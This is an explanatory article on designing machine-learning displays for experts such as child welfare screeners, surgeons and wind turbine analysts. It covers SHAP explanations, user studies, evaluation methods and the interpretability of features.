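# Designing machine-learning interfaces for domain experts in high-risk fields: features, displays and usability

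## What does a machine-learning model show the expert who uses it?

Child welfare screeners are social workers who decide whether to send a report of possible child abuse or neglect for investigation ("screen it in") or close it without one ("screen it out"). In the United States, the reports come from teachers, who must by law report any suspicion, and from other worried people. According to *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), US agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018, screened in 56 per cent of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8 per cent of the cases they investigated. Screening out a real case leaves a child in danger, while screening in a false one can cause a family lasting distress and damage a parent's work and reputation.

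In the Colorado county where these researchers worked, a team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on each case, using a written account of the call and some background on the people involved. Most of that time goes to the details of the case. The team weighs signs of danger, such as a very young child or an adult with a criminal record, against signs of safety, such as a trusted adult in the child's life. The deciding discussion takes a minute or two. The county began to introduce a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 into this process. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide* (2020) describes a score of this kind, which Douglas County, Colorado, began using in early 2019 to help staff decide whether to investigate.

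Surgeons, engineers and many other professionals now see predictions like this one in their work. They are domain experts, people skilled in the field where the decision is made but usually not trained in data science. Designing an interface for them means choosing what to show on the screen besides the number.

### The score and what lies behind it

The score comes from a machine-learning model, a mathematical rule that a computer works out from past cases and then applies to new ones. Each input to the model, such as the child's age, is a feature, and the model's output for one case is its prediction. The screeners' model is a LASSO regression, essentially a weighted sum of the features, with the weights of unhelpful features set to zero. Its developers trained it on 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and past court cases. The model predicts how likely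 the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and the score expresses that likelihood on a scale from 1 to 20.

Zytek (2025), in *Systems for Usable Machine Learning*, points out that the model's features do not include the caller's account. The team has that account, while the model uses years of records, in which a busy person can easily overlook a third or fourth referral. A disagreement between the team and the score therefore does not by itself show which is wrong.

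An augmentation interface is a screen that shows a model's prediction with added information meant to help a person decide. Much of that information consists of explanations. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example by showing that a child's score is high largely because she is an infant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, for example by ranking the features by overall importance. In *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021), Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the Colorado study's senior author, says that screeners cared less about how the model works than about why its prediction differed from their own intuition.

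Transparency is how much an interface shows about a prediction, its inputs and its limits. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its display require. More transparency often increases cognitive load. For example, a table with all 461 features shows more than a table with ten, but a team with five minutes doesn't have time to read the longer one.

Usability is how well people can use a model's output to make better decisions. Zytek's thesis gives a stricter definition, under which a model is usable only if people use its output in their decisions and outcomes measurably improve. By this definition, a screen that everyone likes but that changes no outcome is not usable, and neither is an accurate model that everyone ignores. Designers cannot infer usability from accuracy. *The Cognitive Transaction*, an article on AI in anaesthesia, cites early evidence, mostly from controlled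 settings, that some AI systems perform better alone than clinicians do with the same systems as an aid.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The local explanation in the Colorado tool listed each feature's contribution, which is how much the feature moved the child's prediction up or down from the average. The researchers computed these contributions with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as players in a game and the prediction as their joint payoff, then uses a rule from game theory to divide the payoff among them.

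In an invented example, a model uses two features, the child's age and the number of past referrals. With neither feature known, the best available prediction is the model's average over all cases, here 6. With age alone the prediction is 10, with past referrals alone it is 8, and with both it is 14. Age therefore adds 4 if it is introduced first and 6 if it is introduced second. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order, so it credits age with 5 of the total rise of 8.

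| Order | Age adds | Past referrals add |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then referrals | 10 − 6 = 4 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Referrals first, then age | 14 − 8 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Average (the contribution) | 5 | 3 |

The starting value of 6, plus contributions of 5 from age and 3 from referrals, gives the prediction of 14. Age alone raises the prediction by 4 points and referrals alone raise it by 2, but together they raise it by 8. The averaging splits the 2 extra points from the combination equally between the two features.

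For any number of features, the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already known, and *f(S)* is the prediction with only those known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always one half, which gives the plain averages in the table.

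Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of adding up contributions has three properties at once. The contributions sum to the prediction. A feature that is absent gets zero. And if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other features are doing, its contribution does not fall. The price is computation, since the number of sets *S* doubles with every feature, and software therefore approximates. For a model that is a plain weighted sum of independent features there is a short cut:

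$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between this child's value and the average value, which can mislead a screener. Suppose each past referral adds half a point and the average child in the database has five referrals. A child with three then gets a contribution of 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1, so the screen shows three earlier reports of abuse as lowering the risk. Zewe describes this case and says that a screener who sees it may stop trusting a model that is working correctly. The contribution is relative to other referred children, but the screener may be comparing the child with children in general.

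The uniqueness proof also leaves open what it means for a feature to be "not known". *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that researchers have defined this differently, and that each definition leads to its own set of contributions. One approach averages the model's predictions over cases that share the known values. Another replaces the unknown feature with its value in some reference case. In the invented example, the 10 for "age alone" could be the average prediction for infants, or the prediction for an infant with the reference case's number of referrals. Infants have had little time to collect referrals, so the two predictions could differ, and the 5 points for age would then depend on which one was used. The example took its four predictions as given, but in practice somebody has to decide how to compute them, and the screener never sees that decision.

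A contribution describes how the model reached its prediction, not what causes the risk. The 3 points for past referrals mean that including those referrals in the calculation raised the prediction. If a clerk deleted them from the database, the score would fall, but the child would be no safer. The Colorado screeners asked what could change about a child to reduce the risk, and Zytek and colleagues note that their model could not provide this information because it learned no causal relationships. Contributions have nevertheless become a standard display. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) finds that SHAP is the dominant explanation method in that field, although the prediction models remain largely unused at the bedside.

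### The screener, the surgeon and the turbine engineer

A list of contributions that suits a screening team could be useless or dangerous elsewhere. Zytek and colleagues name five context factors that affect what a person can use, and say there are others. Degree of automation ranges from a machine that acts alone, through one that suggests a decision, to one that only supplies background information. Decision time ranges from an instant to hours. Technical expertise is skill in data science, and domain expertise is skill in the field itself. Risk is the harm a wrong decision can do. The table applies these factors to the screener, to a surgeon during an operation, and to an engineer who keeps wind turbines running.

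| Context factor | Screener | Surgeon, during an operation | Turbine engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | Model supplies a risk score; the team decides | AI marks structures or dangers on the image; the surgeon decides and acts | Model predicts failures; analysts filter them; engineers decide on repairs |
| Decision time | Minutes | Seconds in an emergency, longer for planned choices | Days |
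| Technical expertise | Little or none | Usually limited | Some |
| Domain expertise | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| Risk | High: a child's safety, a family's life | High: some cuts are irreversible | High: costly failures, dangerous climbs |

The surgeon's column needs the most qualification. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026), 83 per cent of the 53 surgeons surveyed rated their knowledge of surgical AI tools as average or lower, and 79 per cent had never used one while operating. Recruitment began at a course on minimally invasive surgery, which probably drew people more interested in new technology than most. The surgeons rated software that recognises anatomy at 4.57 out of 5 for usefulness and software that guides decisions at 3.51. They were judging still images, but their preference fits what happened in live use. *Real-time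 multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes 15 stomach operations with an AI overlay on the video, in which the surgeons relied on their own visual judgement and used the overlay to confirm it.

Whether a system should inform or advise is unsettled in other areas of medicine too. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergencies such as severe blood loss, the clinicians interviewed were open to AI support, but there was a tension between giving them clear advice and leaving room for their clinical judgement.

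Surgeons and screeners differ most in how much time they have to decide. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* notes that sudden bleeding demands a decision within seconds, while choosing how much tissue to remove allows some thought. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, recommends overlays, colour and brief text for the operating room, and rules out complex graphs and dense tables of numbers. The display that the screeners liked best, a sorted table of contributions, would go against that advice.

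But the same surgeon also makes decisions at a desk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) describes how an estimate of risk before heart surgery enters the consent conversation and influences whether a borderline patient is offered an operation. A surgeon in that position has time to read the reasons for an estimate. The context factors therefore depend on the decision rather than the profession, so a hospital that asks what "surgeons" need from a model is asking too broad a question.

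Turbine engineers have much more time to make decisions than screeners do. Zytek worked with the energy company Iberdrola on models that predict the failure of a turbine's brake pads up to 30 days ahead, using about 300 features that summarise sensor readings. A team of data analysts looks at the predictions first, sorts them by urgency, and passes on alerts and monthly summaries. The engineers, who know the machinery, then decide which turbines need an inspection. They seldom see the model's output directly, so in practice they see only what the analysts select. Because analysts and engineers have days to spare and some experience with data, they can use trends over time and sensor summaries that would confuse a screener.

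Domain expertise and risk are the same in all three columns, so they cannot explain why the displays differ. "High risk" is an especially broad category, since it includes both a worn brake pad and an endangered child. Comparing a child with similar children raises questions of fairness that comparing a turbine with similar turbines does not. Zytek later added to the original five considerations, including the ethical weight of the decision, how much the experts already trust computational tools, and how much of the relevant evidence the model leaves out. These additions are sensible, but they come from a handful of case studies that differ in many ways at once. None of the studies held the task constant while varying a single factor, such as the time available, so they cannot show how much any one factor matters by itself.

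### Seven usability challenges and what a designer can add

The same context factors help determine which problems arise when an expert is shown a prediction. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 55 papers on applied and explainable machine learning and identified seven usability challenges. For each, they proposed adding information or, in one case, a more drastic remedy.

- Experts may not trust the model. The proposed help is global and local explanations, figures on the model's performance, and a record of its past predictions with what happened afterwards.
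- Experts may disagree with a prediction and have no means of resolving the disagreement. A local explanation lets them compare the features behind the score with their own reasons.
- The consequences of acting may be unclear. Here the designer can add a cost-benefit analysis, which sets the expected gains of an action against its costs, or the record of past predictions and results.
- Accountability may be missing, or experts may lack protection when someone holds them to account. Local explanations and performance figures are the suggested additions.
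- Experts may have ethical concerns, for instance about bias or about reducing a complicated life to one number. The suggestions are explanations of both kinds, the record of past results, and fairness metrics, which measure how biased a model is.
- The prediction target, meaning the thing that the model predicts, may be confusing. A cost-benefit analysis could help, or further analysis of what the target signifies in practice.
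- The target may be unhelpful, in that it has no bearing on the decision at hand. No display repairs this, and the developers have to retrain the model on a new target.

These pairings are proposals from a reading of the literature, and a designer should treat them as hypotheses. Local explanations are paired with four of the seven challenges, but they are a weak remedy for at least one of them, bias. Zytek warns that a model's bias can be spread across several innocent-looking features that stand in for a sensitive one, and that a person reading a list of contributions would not recognise it. Fairness metrics, which compare the model's results between groups, are better for detecting bias.

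Not every challenge arises in every setting. The Colorado screeners faced four: trust, disagreement, ethics and a confusing prediction target. Others did not arise because the screeners were already responsible for each decision and knew its likely consequences from their training, and because the developers had built the model for their task.

The confusing target is perhaps the hardest of the four problems to fix with an explanation. A score of 15 reflects the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Removal is an official action that overlaps with abuse but is not the same thing. But the screener has to decide whether to send an investigator this week. Zytek and colleagues hoped that a list of contributions would make the score's meaning more concrete. The list can show which features contributed to a score of 15, but not what that score implies for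 the screener's decision.

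## How do designers find out what experts need?

The list of contributions was one of five displays that Zytek and colleagues designed for the Colorado screeners. They settled on it after a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors who regularly make screening decisions for the county. The researchers watched them screen cases, tested the score alone with them, interviewed them, showed them mock-ups and finally ran two user studies. Each step revealed something the earlier ones had missed, and the results of the last step went against some of the screeners' earlier requests.

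### Watching the work, then adding the score

In December 2019 the researchers spent two days in the county, watching nine people screen referrals without a model. A supervisor reads each referral first and sends the most urgent ones straight to investigation, so the team that would receive the score sees only the rest, usually the next day. The team weighs signs of danger and safety, which it calls "risk factors" and "protective factors" and often lists side by side. This habit happened to suit SHAP well, because the researchers could label contributions as risk and protective factors, and nobody had to learn what a "positive contribution" to a risk of abuse meant.

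In the second step, the 19 screeners and supervisors formed three teams of the usual size and met by video. Each team decided seven to nine real past referrals from the county. The referrals were unfiltered, so some screeners may have recognised a case. The teams had their normal information plus the risk score, but no explanation of the score. Afterwards, the researchers asked how they had used each score.

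The researchers identified the screeners' four usability challenges from these answers. The teams did not trust the score and tended to disregard it when it went against their intuition. When the researchers asked one team whether a score had made them reconsider, the team said no, they were just surprised that it was so low. The teams had no good way to resolve a disagreement with the model, so they sometimes ignored the score and sometimes guessed at the reason for it. The prediction target confused them, and one team said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. Finally, they had ethical concerns, in particular that people would look at the number and stop thinking critically.

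One of the examples of disagreement is arguably a success. A team that saw a surprisingly high score thought harder about the reason and looked again at the family's history, which is roughly what the developers would have hoped for. But the team had no indication of where in the history to look.

Zytek and colleagues ruled out missing accountability, unclear consequences and an unhelpful prediction target. Their case for ruling out the target is weak because it relies on what the developers intended. If a team does not know how to use a score, the target may be confusing or unhelpful, and researchers cannot tell which from a day of simulated cases.

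### Five mock-ups and the objection to similar cases

The researchers then asked all 19 people what they would like to see next to the score, and suggested some possibilities. The screeners were confident they would want to know why the model made its predictions. They thought it would help to know how important each factor was, wanted to know what steps the model takes, and were interested in what-if questions. Some also wanted to see similar past cases, while others thought this would be too much to take in, so the answers did little to narrow down what to build.

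The researchers spent five months designing five interfaces and revising them with the screeners. They expected the list of contributions to help with all four challenges, and each of the other interfaces to help with two.

| Interface | What it displays | Screeners' response to the mock-up |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | The contribution of each factor to this child's score | The most interesting of the five; they wanted risk and protective factors side by side |
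| Sandbox | The new score if some of the child's factors had different values | People could mistake it for advice; useful for supervisors who review decisions |
| Similar cases | Timelines of referrals, investigations and removals for past children with similar factor values | Could lead to poor decisions; keep it out of screening |
| Global factor importance | A ranking of factors across all cases, with figures on the model's performance | Intuitive, but too much during a decision; useful for training |
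| Factor distributions | For a chosen score, the factor values of past children who received it, and the share removed from home | Too much during a decision; useful for training and for finding gaps in services |

The similar cases came from a nearest-neighbours algorithm, which treats each case as a point whose coordinates are its factor values and picks the past cases closest to the current one. In the mock-up, every factor counted equally. The screeners objected to the use of similar cases rather than to the algorithm, because their profession discourages basing a decision on an earlier case that looks similar. Doing so can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if the authorities removed a child from home in an earlier case, a screener who notices the resemblance may be more inclined to send an investigator to the new family, which makes another removal more likely.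 If that child is also removed, the next screener sees two removals among the similar cases.

County officials suggested using the interface only to review unusual predictions after the fact. Zytek and colleagues left it out of their user studies, so there is no evidence on whether it would have helped or harmed the screeners' decisions.

Physicians raised a comparable objection in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*. The designers showed them an explanation made up of simple rules that approximated the AI system's behaviour. The physicians all wanted it removed. They worried that the rules would make the system look simpler than it was, and that less experienced staff would learn rules that nobody had validated clinically. One physician called this "false security". The designers took the advice and did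 not show this explanation to the nurses in the study.

Design sessions seem to be good at bringing out objections like these, because a screener does not need experience with machine learning to know that her profession distrusts comparisons between families. But these objections are also predictions about how other people will behave, and neither project tested whether they were right.

The screeners' suggestions for other uses are harder to interpret. They may have wanted global explanations for training and the sandbox for supervision, or they may have been politely avoiding telling the researchers that the displays didn't help with their own work. No one later tested the displays for either use.

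### What the screeners found helpful, and why they trusted the model

The researchers ran the first user study with 12 data scientists, machine-learning developers and social scientists who had no screening experience, to find basic problems with the interface before taking up the screeners' time. The second study had 13 of the county's screeners. Participants in both studies watched a short video about the tool and then received seven case descriptions, each with a score and four of the five interfaces. For each case they decided whether to screen it in, rated their trust in the model and their confidence in the decision, and marked which interfaces had been helpful. The non-experts completed 75 of a possible 84 case analyses, and the screeners completed 73 of a possible 91.

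The case descriptions were real accounts from callers, with the names changed. The factor values were synthetic to protect privacy. The researchers trained a generative model on the county's records to produce artificial records with similar patterns.

Screeners and non-experts both marked the list of contributions as helpful far more often than any other display. Screeners did so in 91.8 per cent of their analyses, against 20.5 per cent for factor distributions and 16.4 per cent for the sandbox. Among non-experts, the figures were 90.7 per cent for the contributions, 22.6 per cent for the sandbox and 8.0 per cent for factor distributions. Neither group ever marked global factor importance as helpful.

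These figures probably overstate the contributions page's lead somewhat. Because the screeners had liked the contributions in the mock-ups, the researchers made that page the default, so participants saw it first and had to click to reach the others, which a busy person might never do. The 73 analyses also came from only 13 people, who presumably tended to return to the same pages. The difference between 20.5 and 16.4 per cent is 15 analyses against 12 and means very little. The gap between the contributions and everything else is much too large for sampling error to explain, but the study cannot show how much of it came from the default page.

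The two groups differed much more in how far they said they relied on the model. Non-experts reported using it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 per cent of cases, compared with 15.6 per cent for screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely. Another used the score to justify screening a case out without looking at the factors in detail. The screeners analysed every case themselves and treated the model as an extra flag.

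Zytek and colleagues also asked the screeners what had made them trust the model more or less, and sorted the answers by how much trust the screeners had reported. They found reasons for trust in 41 answers and reasons for distrust in 12.

| Reason for trusting the model | Answers | Reason for distrusting it | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score agreed with the screener's intuition | 10 | The model left out a key fact | 3 |
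| Seeing the risk and protective factors in general | 8 | The score disagreed with the screener's intuition | 3 |
| A specific factor on the list | 8 | The weight given to some factors seemed wrong | 2 |
| More information or understanding in general | 6 | The information was confusing | 2 |
| The number of factors on the list | 5 | The screener wanted more information | 2 |
| The explanation agreed with the screener's intuition | 3 | | |
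| The sandbox | 1 | | |

Half of the reasons for trust concern the list of contributions, but 13 of the 41 are that the model or its explanation agreed with the screener. This is understandable, since agreement is the only evidence of accuracy that a screener gets on the day. But relying on it is a problem, because the model is most useful when it detects something the team has missed, and in those cases it will disagree with them.

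Some of the distrust seems well founded. One screener pointed out that a case was a matter for the police, not child protection, which the model could not take into account. A complaint about discrepancies between the referral and the tool is weaker evidence, because the study paired real accounts with artificial records, and this may have created the discrepancies.

### Two wind-turbine analysts and twenty turbines

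The Colorado work needed time from people who already had demanding jobs. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recommends working through "bridges", people in an organisation who understand both the field and how it uses machine learning. In Colorado the bridges were social scientists, who organised contact with the screeners and helped explain the possible displays to them. At Iberdrola they were the data analysts who filter predictions for the turbine engineers.

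Zytek's thesis describes the turbine project in full. She and her colleagues mapped the organisation in an hour-long interview with one analyst, then met weekly with a team of three over several years. The analysts' requests shaped the tool throughout. For example, the models made predictions for many turbines at several future dates, and the analysts kept losing track of the predictions. The researchers therefore added a summary page where the analysts could pick out every turbine with a predicted failure.

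For the evaluation, two analysts spent 40 minutes using the tool to review 20 turbines from historical data as they would at work. The models predicted failure throughout the period for one turbine, a change from normal to failure for two, a change from failure back to normal for nine, and no failure for eight. The analysts answered questions about what they would report and which urgent alerts they would send, and rated how useful each page was. The tool logged every page they opened and every filter they applied.

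The two analysts spent most of their time on the summary page and the page showing the contributions behind single predictions. They gave these pages and the page on the model's overall behaviour the top rating, "extremely useful". The what-if page and a page that charted changes over time had average ratings above "very useful". One analyst never used the page for comparing a turbine at different times.

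Zytek expected the pages about time to be popular because the analysts would want to know why a prediction had changed. The analysts did want to know, and were surprised to see turbines go from "failure" back to "normal". But they spent much less time on those pages than on the summary and the contributions, and asked for the change to be explained on the summary page. They rated the page on changes over time highly, and without the log, that rating would have seemed a reason to leave the page unchanged.

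The log also needs interpreting. In it, the analysts spent more time on turbines with no predicted failure, even though they were looking for failures. Most of that time went to a single turbine that they seem to have used to learn the tool. Excluding that turbine, they spent 17 minutes on explanations for turbines with predicted failures and 1.33 minutes on explanations for the others.

The displays that both projects considered can be set side by side.

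| Display | Screeners | Turbine analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to one prediction | Helpful in 91.8% of analyses | Top rating, heavy use |
| What-if changes | Helpful in 16.4% | Better than "very useful" on average |
| The model's overall behaviour | Global importance never helpful | Top rating |
| Similar past cases | Rejected at the mock-up stage | Requested in 2023, not part of the test |

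The list of contributions carried over from Colorado, with its "risk" and "protective" labels and the option of seeing them side by side. The analysts, unlike the screeners, were interested in global explanations. This makes sense because their job includes monthly reports on trends across the whole fleet, while a screening team has a few minutes to consider one child. Fairness is not a concern with turbines, so the screeners' objection to similar cases did not apply, and the analysts' team asked for a page of similar ones.

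Despite the high ratings, neither analyst would have sent an urgent alert on the basis of the tool. Zytek was not surprised, because such alerts are rare and have serious consequences, and the analysts would check more familiar sources first. One analyst would also have left the explanations out of the reports to the engineers until people trusted the system more. The other would have reported which turbines had predicted failures and which components were involved, but wanted to know how uncertain the predictions were.

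Both analysts treated the pages as a way to check the model, whereas Zytek had hoped they would use them to find out what might be wrong with a turbine. She suspects her team encouraged this by using the word "explanation" throughout. The engineers who decide on repairs did not take part in the test. Bridges save everyone time, but a designer who relies on them may build a tool that suits them rather than the people who make the decisions.

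### Three levels of evaluation

Zytek and colleagues describe their child welfare work using Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's 2017 scheme, which divides evaluations of explanations into three kinds by who takes part and what they do.

- In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts use the explanations in a real application. This is the most realistic kind and also the most expensive, since it needs a lot of time from a small group of busy people.
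- In a human-grounded evaluation, people without the expertise do a simplified task. Participants are much easier to find, but the researchers have to assume that experts would behave in a similar way.
- In a functionally-grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. The researchers choose a formal property as a stand-in for a good explanation, such as fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed, and measure that.

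The Sibyl studies are a rare test of the human-grounded approach because non-experts and experts did the same task. Both groups preferred the same interface, with figures about one percentage point apart, but the non-experts were three times as likely to report heavy use of the model. If the researchers had stopped after the first study, with non-experts, they would have chosen the right display but badly misjudged how much its users would rely on the score.

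A more basic limit of functionally-grounded evaluation is that fidelity doesn't show whether an explanation will help a particular person. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to analyse when explanations help. An explanation can help someone who makes poor use of the raw features if it gives them better information for less mental effort, but only if they already know something about how that information relates to the outcome. Both conditions depend on the person as well as the explanation, so the same list of contributions could help a screener and be worthless to somebody else, even though its fidelity is the same.

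Zytek and colleagues call their work application-grounded. The participants fit that label, since all 13 screeners were real experts, but the task fits it only partly. The screeners read real accounts of abuse, but they answered individually, whereas in the county a team discusses each case. The records were also artificial, and no child's safety depended on the result.

The most important thing the study did not measure is decision quality. The records were artificial and had no outcomes, so the researchers could not know whether screeners who used the contributions decided better, worse or the same. They acknowledge this and describe what they measured as perceived usefulness. Under the strict definition in Zytek's thesis, a model is usable only if outcomes improve, so the study could not have shown that any of the interfaces made the model usable.

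Measuring outcomes is difficult even when the data are real. Brake pads fail about once a month across all of the company's turbines, so a trial that counted failures would take too long to detect an improvement. Total downtime is easy to record but depends on many other factors. Zytek therefore plans to track the share of analysts' alerts that the engineers consider worth investigating. The company already uses this figure and has found that it correlates well with turbine efficiency. However, it is an indirect measure of how well the turbines work, and it could rise simply because the alerts look more convincing. The problem is harder in child welfare, where the best evidence comes from randomised field trials.

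### What experts ask for and what they use

In the interviews, the screeners wanted to know how the model worked and were curious about what-if questions. In the user study, they had a page on global factor importance, which they never found helpful, and a what-if sandbox, which they found helpful in about one case in six. Some factors also made no sense to screeners in the form the model used, a problem that was clear at once in the study but had not come up in the interviews.

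Zytek recommends watching experts work first, and then having them complete realistic tasks with the tool. She concludes that asking experts what information they want is often unhelpful, because people who are new to machine learning don't know what is possible and find it hard to imagine using information they have never had. Showing them a proposal and asking for comments is not much better, because they have little reason to turn down extra information they can ignore, and careful criticism takes time. Long-standing collaborators are especially likely to give vague, positive feedback.

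Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports her, though many of the studies are small. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses considered suggested changes to a hospital shift plan. Each participant saw six suggestions with a short reason attached, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Of 49 comments about the explanations, 32 were positive and four negative, and several participants said the reasons made them more willing to follow the advice. But on average they accepted 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it found no sign of the one they described.

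The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. When the screen showed reasons for the suggestions, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reassured participants, who relied on them instead of checking the plan. That would be worrying, but participants may have looked at the suggestions longer simply because there was more text to read. Three participants never noticed the reasons, which a questionnaire about explanations could easily have missed.

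Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people performed differently with useful explanations than with empty ones, which mostly restated facts from their instructions, but were equally satisfied with both. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the prediction to change, improved performance but got the lowest satisfaction ratings of any style. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar findings, including a case where people preferred and trusted the interface that gave them worse results.

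Experts may, however, be better judges of an explanation than novices. *Beyond Satisfaction* tested only people without relevant knowledge, and mentions some evidence that ratings from domain experts are more informative. This is plausible when a screener says that a factor is irrelevant to abuse, but less so when she says that a page was "helpful", because she rarely finds out whether her decision was right.

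Experts may rate an explanation highly and still not want to use it. The medical experts in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) gave AI-generated explanations good marks for plausibility, comprehensibility and completeness, but preferred not to use them to explain a case to a colleague. When asked about this in follow-up interviews, they said nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. So interviews are useful after a test, when there is a specific behaviour to explain.

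Opinions can also change once people have tried a tool. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians rated how comfortable they would be using machine learning to estimate the age of a pregnancy. Their average rating fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 after it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A designer who had surveyed them only beforehand would have missed this drop.

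Experts may also be wrong about what their colleagues need. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said that explanations matter most to junior staff, who are still learning. Junior clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) rated the explanatory features highly, but in the screen recordings they interacted with the tool less than their senior colleagues did. Only three junior clinicians were recorded, so this is only a reason to check the nurse's assumption.

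Usage is also an imperfect measure of need. An expert may spend a long time on a page because it is confusing, or a few seconds because she finds her answer immediately. Zytek also raises an ethical argument for giving experts what they ask for. If the people responsible for a decision feel they need an explanation, withholding it could be disrespectful, even when the designers believe decisions would be better without it. She leaves the question open. Designers can take the request seriously and still test the explanation's effects.

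A Norwegian hospital project shows how much a team can learn by testing early. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows the developers of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Specialists usually cannot diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one or two years old, and they describe their early judgement as a gut feeling. The developers assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. They tried several explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. They then decided to build a simple application and show it to them.

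Over 18 months, the team ran videos of nine infants through the system. After each one, they met the clinicians for feedback and decided what to build before the next infant arrived. The clinicians were willing to trust a prediction once they could examine it and compare it with their own assessment. A simple graph of the prediction was enough for this, and they didn't need a detailed account of the model. Sporsem and colleagues argue that developers discover such needs best through repeated prototyping and observation.

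The team worked with only three clinicians, and the hospital allowed them to see a prediction only after they had decided on the infant's treatment. This protected the infants from an untested system, but the clinicians were judging a prediction that could no longer affect their decision. They might want more from the graph if they saw it before deciding.

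## Which features should the expert see, and in what words?

The Colorado model is a weighted sum, one of the simplest kinds of machine-learning model, and researchers often cite such models as inherently interpretable. The screeners still struggled with its explanations. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) trace most of the confusion and distrust to the features rather than to the model or the type of explanation. Yet people had chosen these features by hand and described them in ordinary English, which is all that many researchers require of an "interpretable feature".

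### Siblings, ages and missing birth dates

The first version of the screeners' tool showed each yes/no feature as a description followed by "True" or "False", as the model stores it. Screeners had to decode lines such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One screener found "true" and "false" hard to interpret and asked for statements like "no perpetrator named". Zytek and colleagues rewrote the list so that every line states something true about the child. For example, "Child has siblings: False" became "Child does not have siblings".

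Age caused a different problem. The model has one feature for the child's age in years and a separate yes/no feature for each age group, such as "child is less than 1 year old". The age groups help because the model is a weighted sum, which could otherwise only change the risk by the same amount for every year of age. But the screen then showed several lines about age that could seem to contradict each other, for instance when an age group contributed a lot and age in years did not. In the what-if sandbox, users could also change one age feature without changing the others, so they could enter a child who was both ten years old and less than 1 year old. The researchers merged the age features into one and added up their contributions.

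The list showed that two parents had no date of birth on record, and a long blue bar indicated that this lowered the child's score considerably. One screener could not imagine how that was protective. Rewording the feature could not have helped, because it was already easy to understand. Its connection with abuse is unclear, and the researchers do not explain why the model learned it. Perhaps the county has fewer details about parents it has seldom dealt with, so a missing date suggests a short history with the agency. Screeners had similar doubts about features recording that a family received food aid, which seemed to them unrelated to what the model predicts.

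### Ten properties of a feature

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues looked for a definition of "interpretable feature" in 106 papers from 19 leading journals and conferences. Only 30 defined the term, and only one measured with users how interpretable its features were. The researchers therefore drew up their own list of properties from five projects they had worked on, though they do not regard it as complete.

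| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with what the model predicts | A car's horsepower, for its top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model can take it as input without an error | A yes/no column for "blue", where the model cannot process the word |
| Model-ready | It is in the final form that the developers used in training | Horsepower on a standardised scale |
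| Readable | It uses words and codes that users know | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | It uses the phrasing most natural to users | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe it relates to what the model predicts | Horsepower, but not a missing birth date |
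| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into an idea that users already have | "Participation" in an online course |
| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data | Average heart rate, next to the recorded signal |
| Simulatable | Users know enough to recalculate it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which could be a total, an average or a trend |

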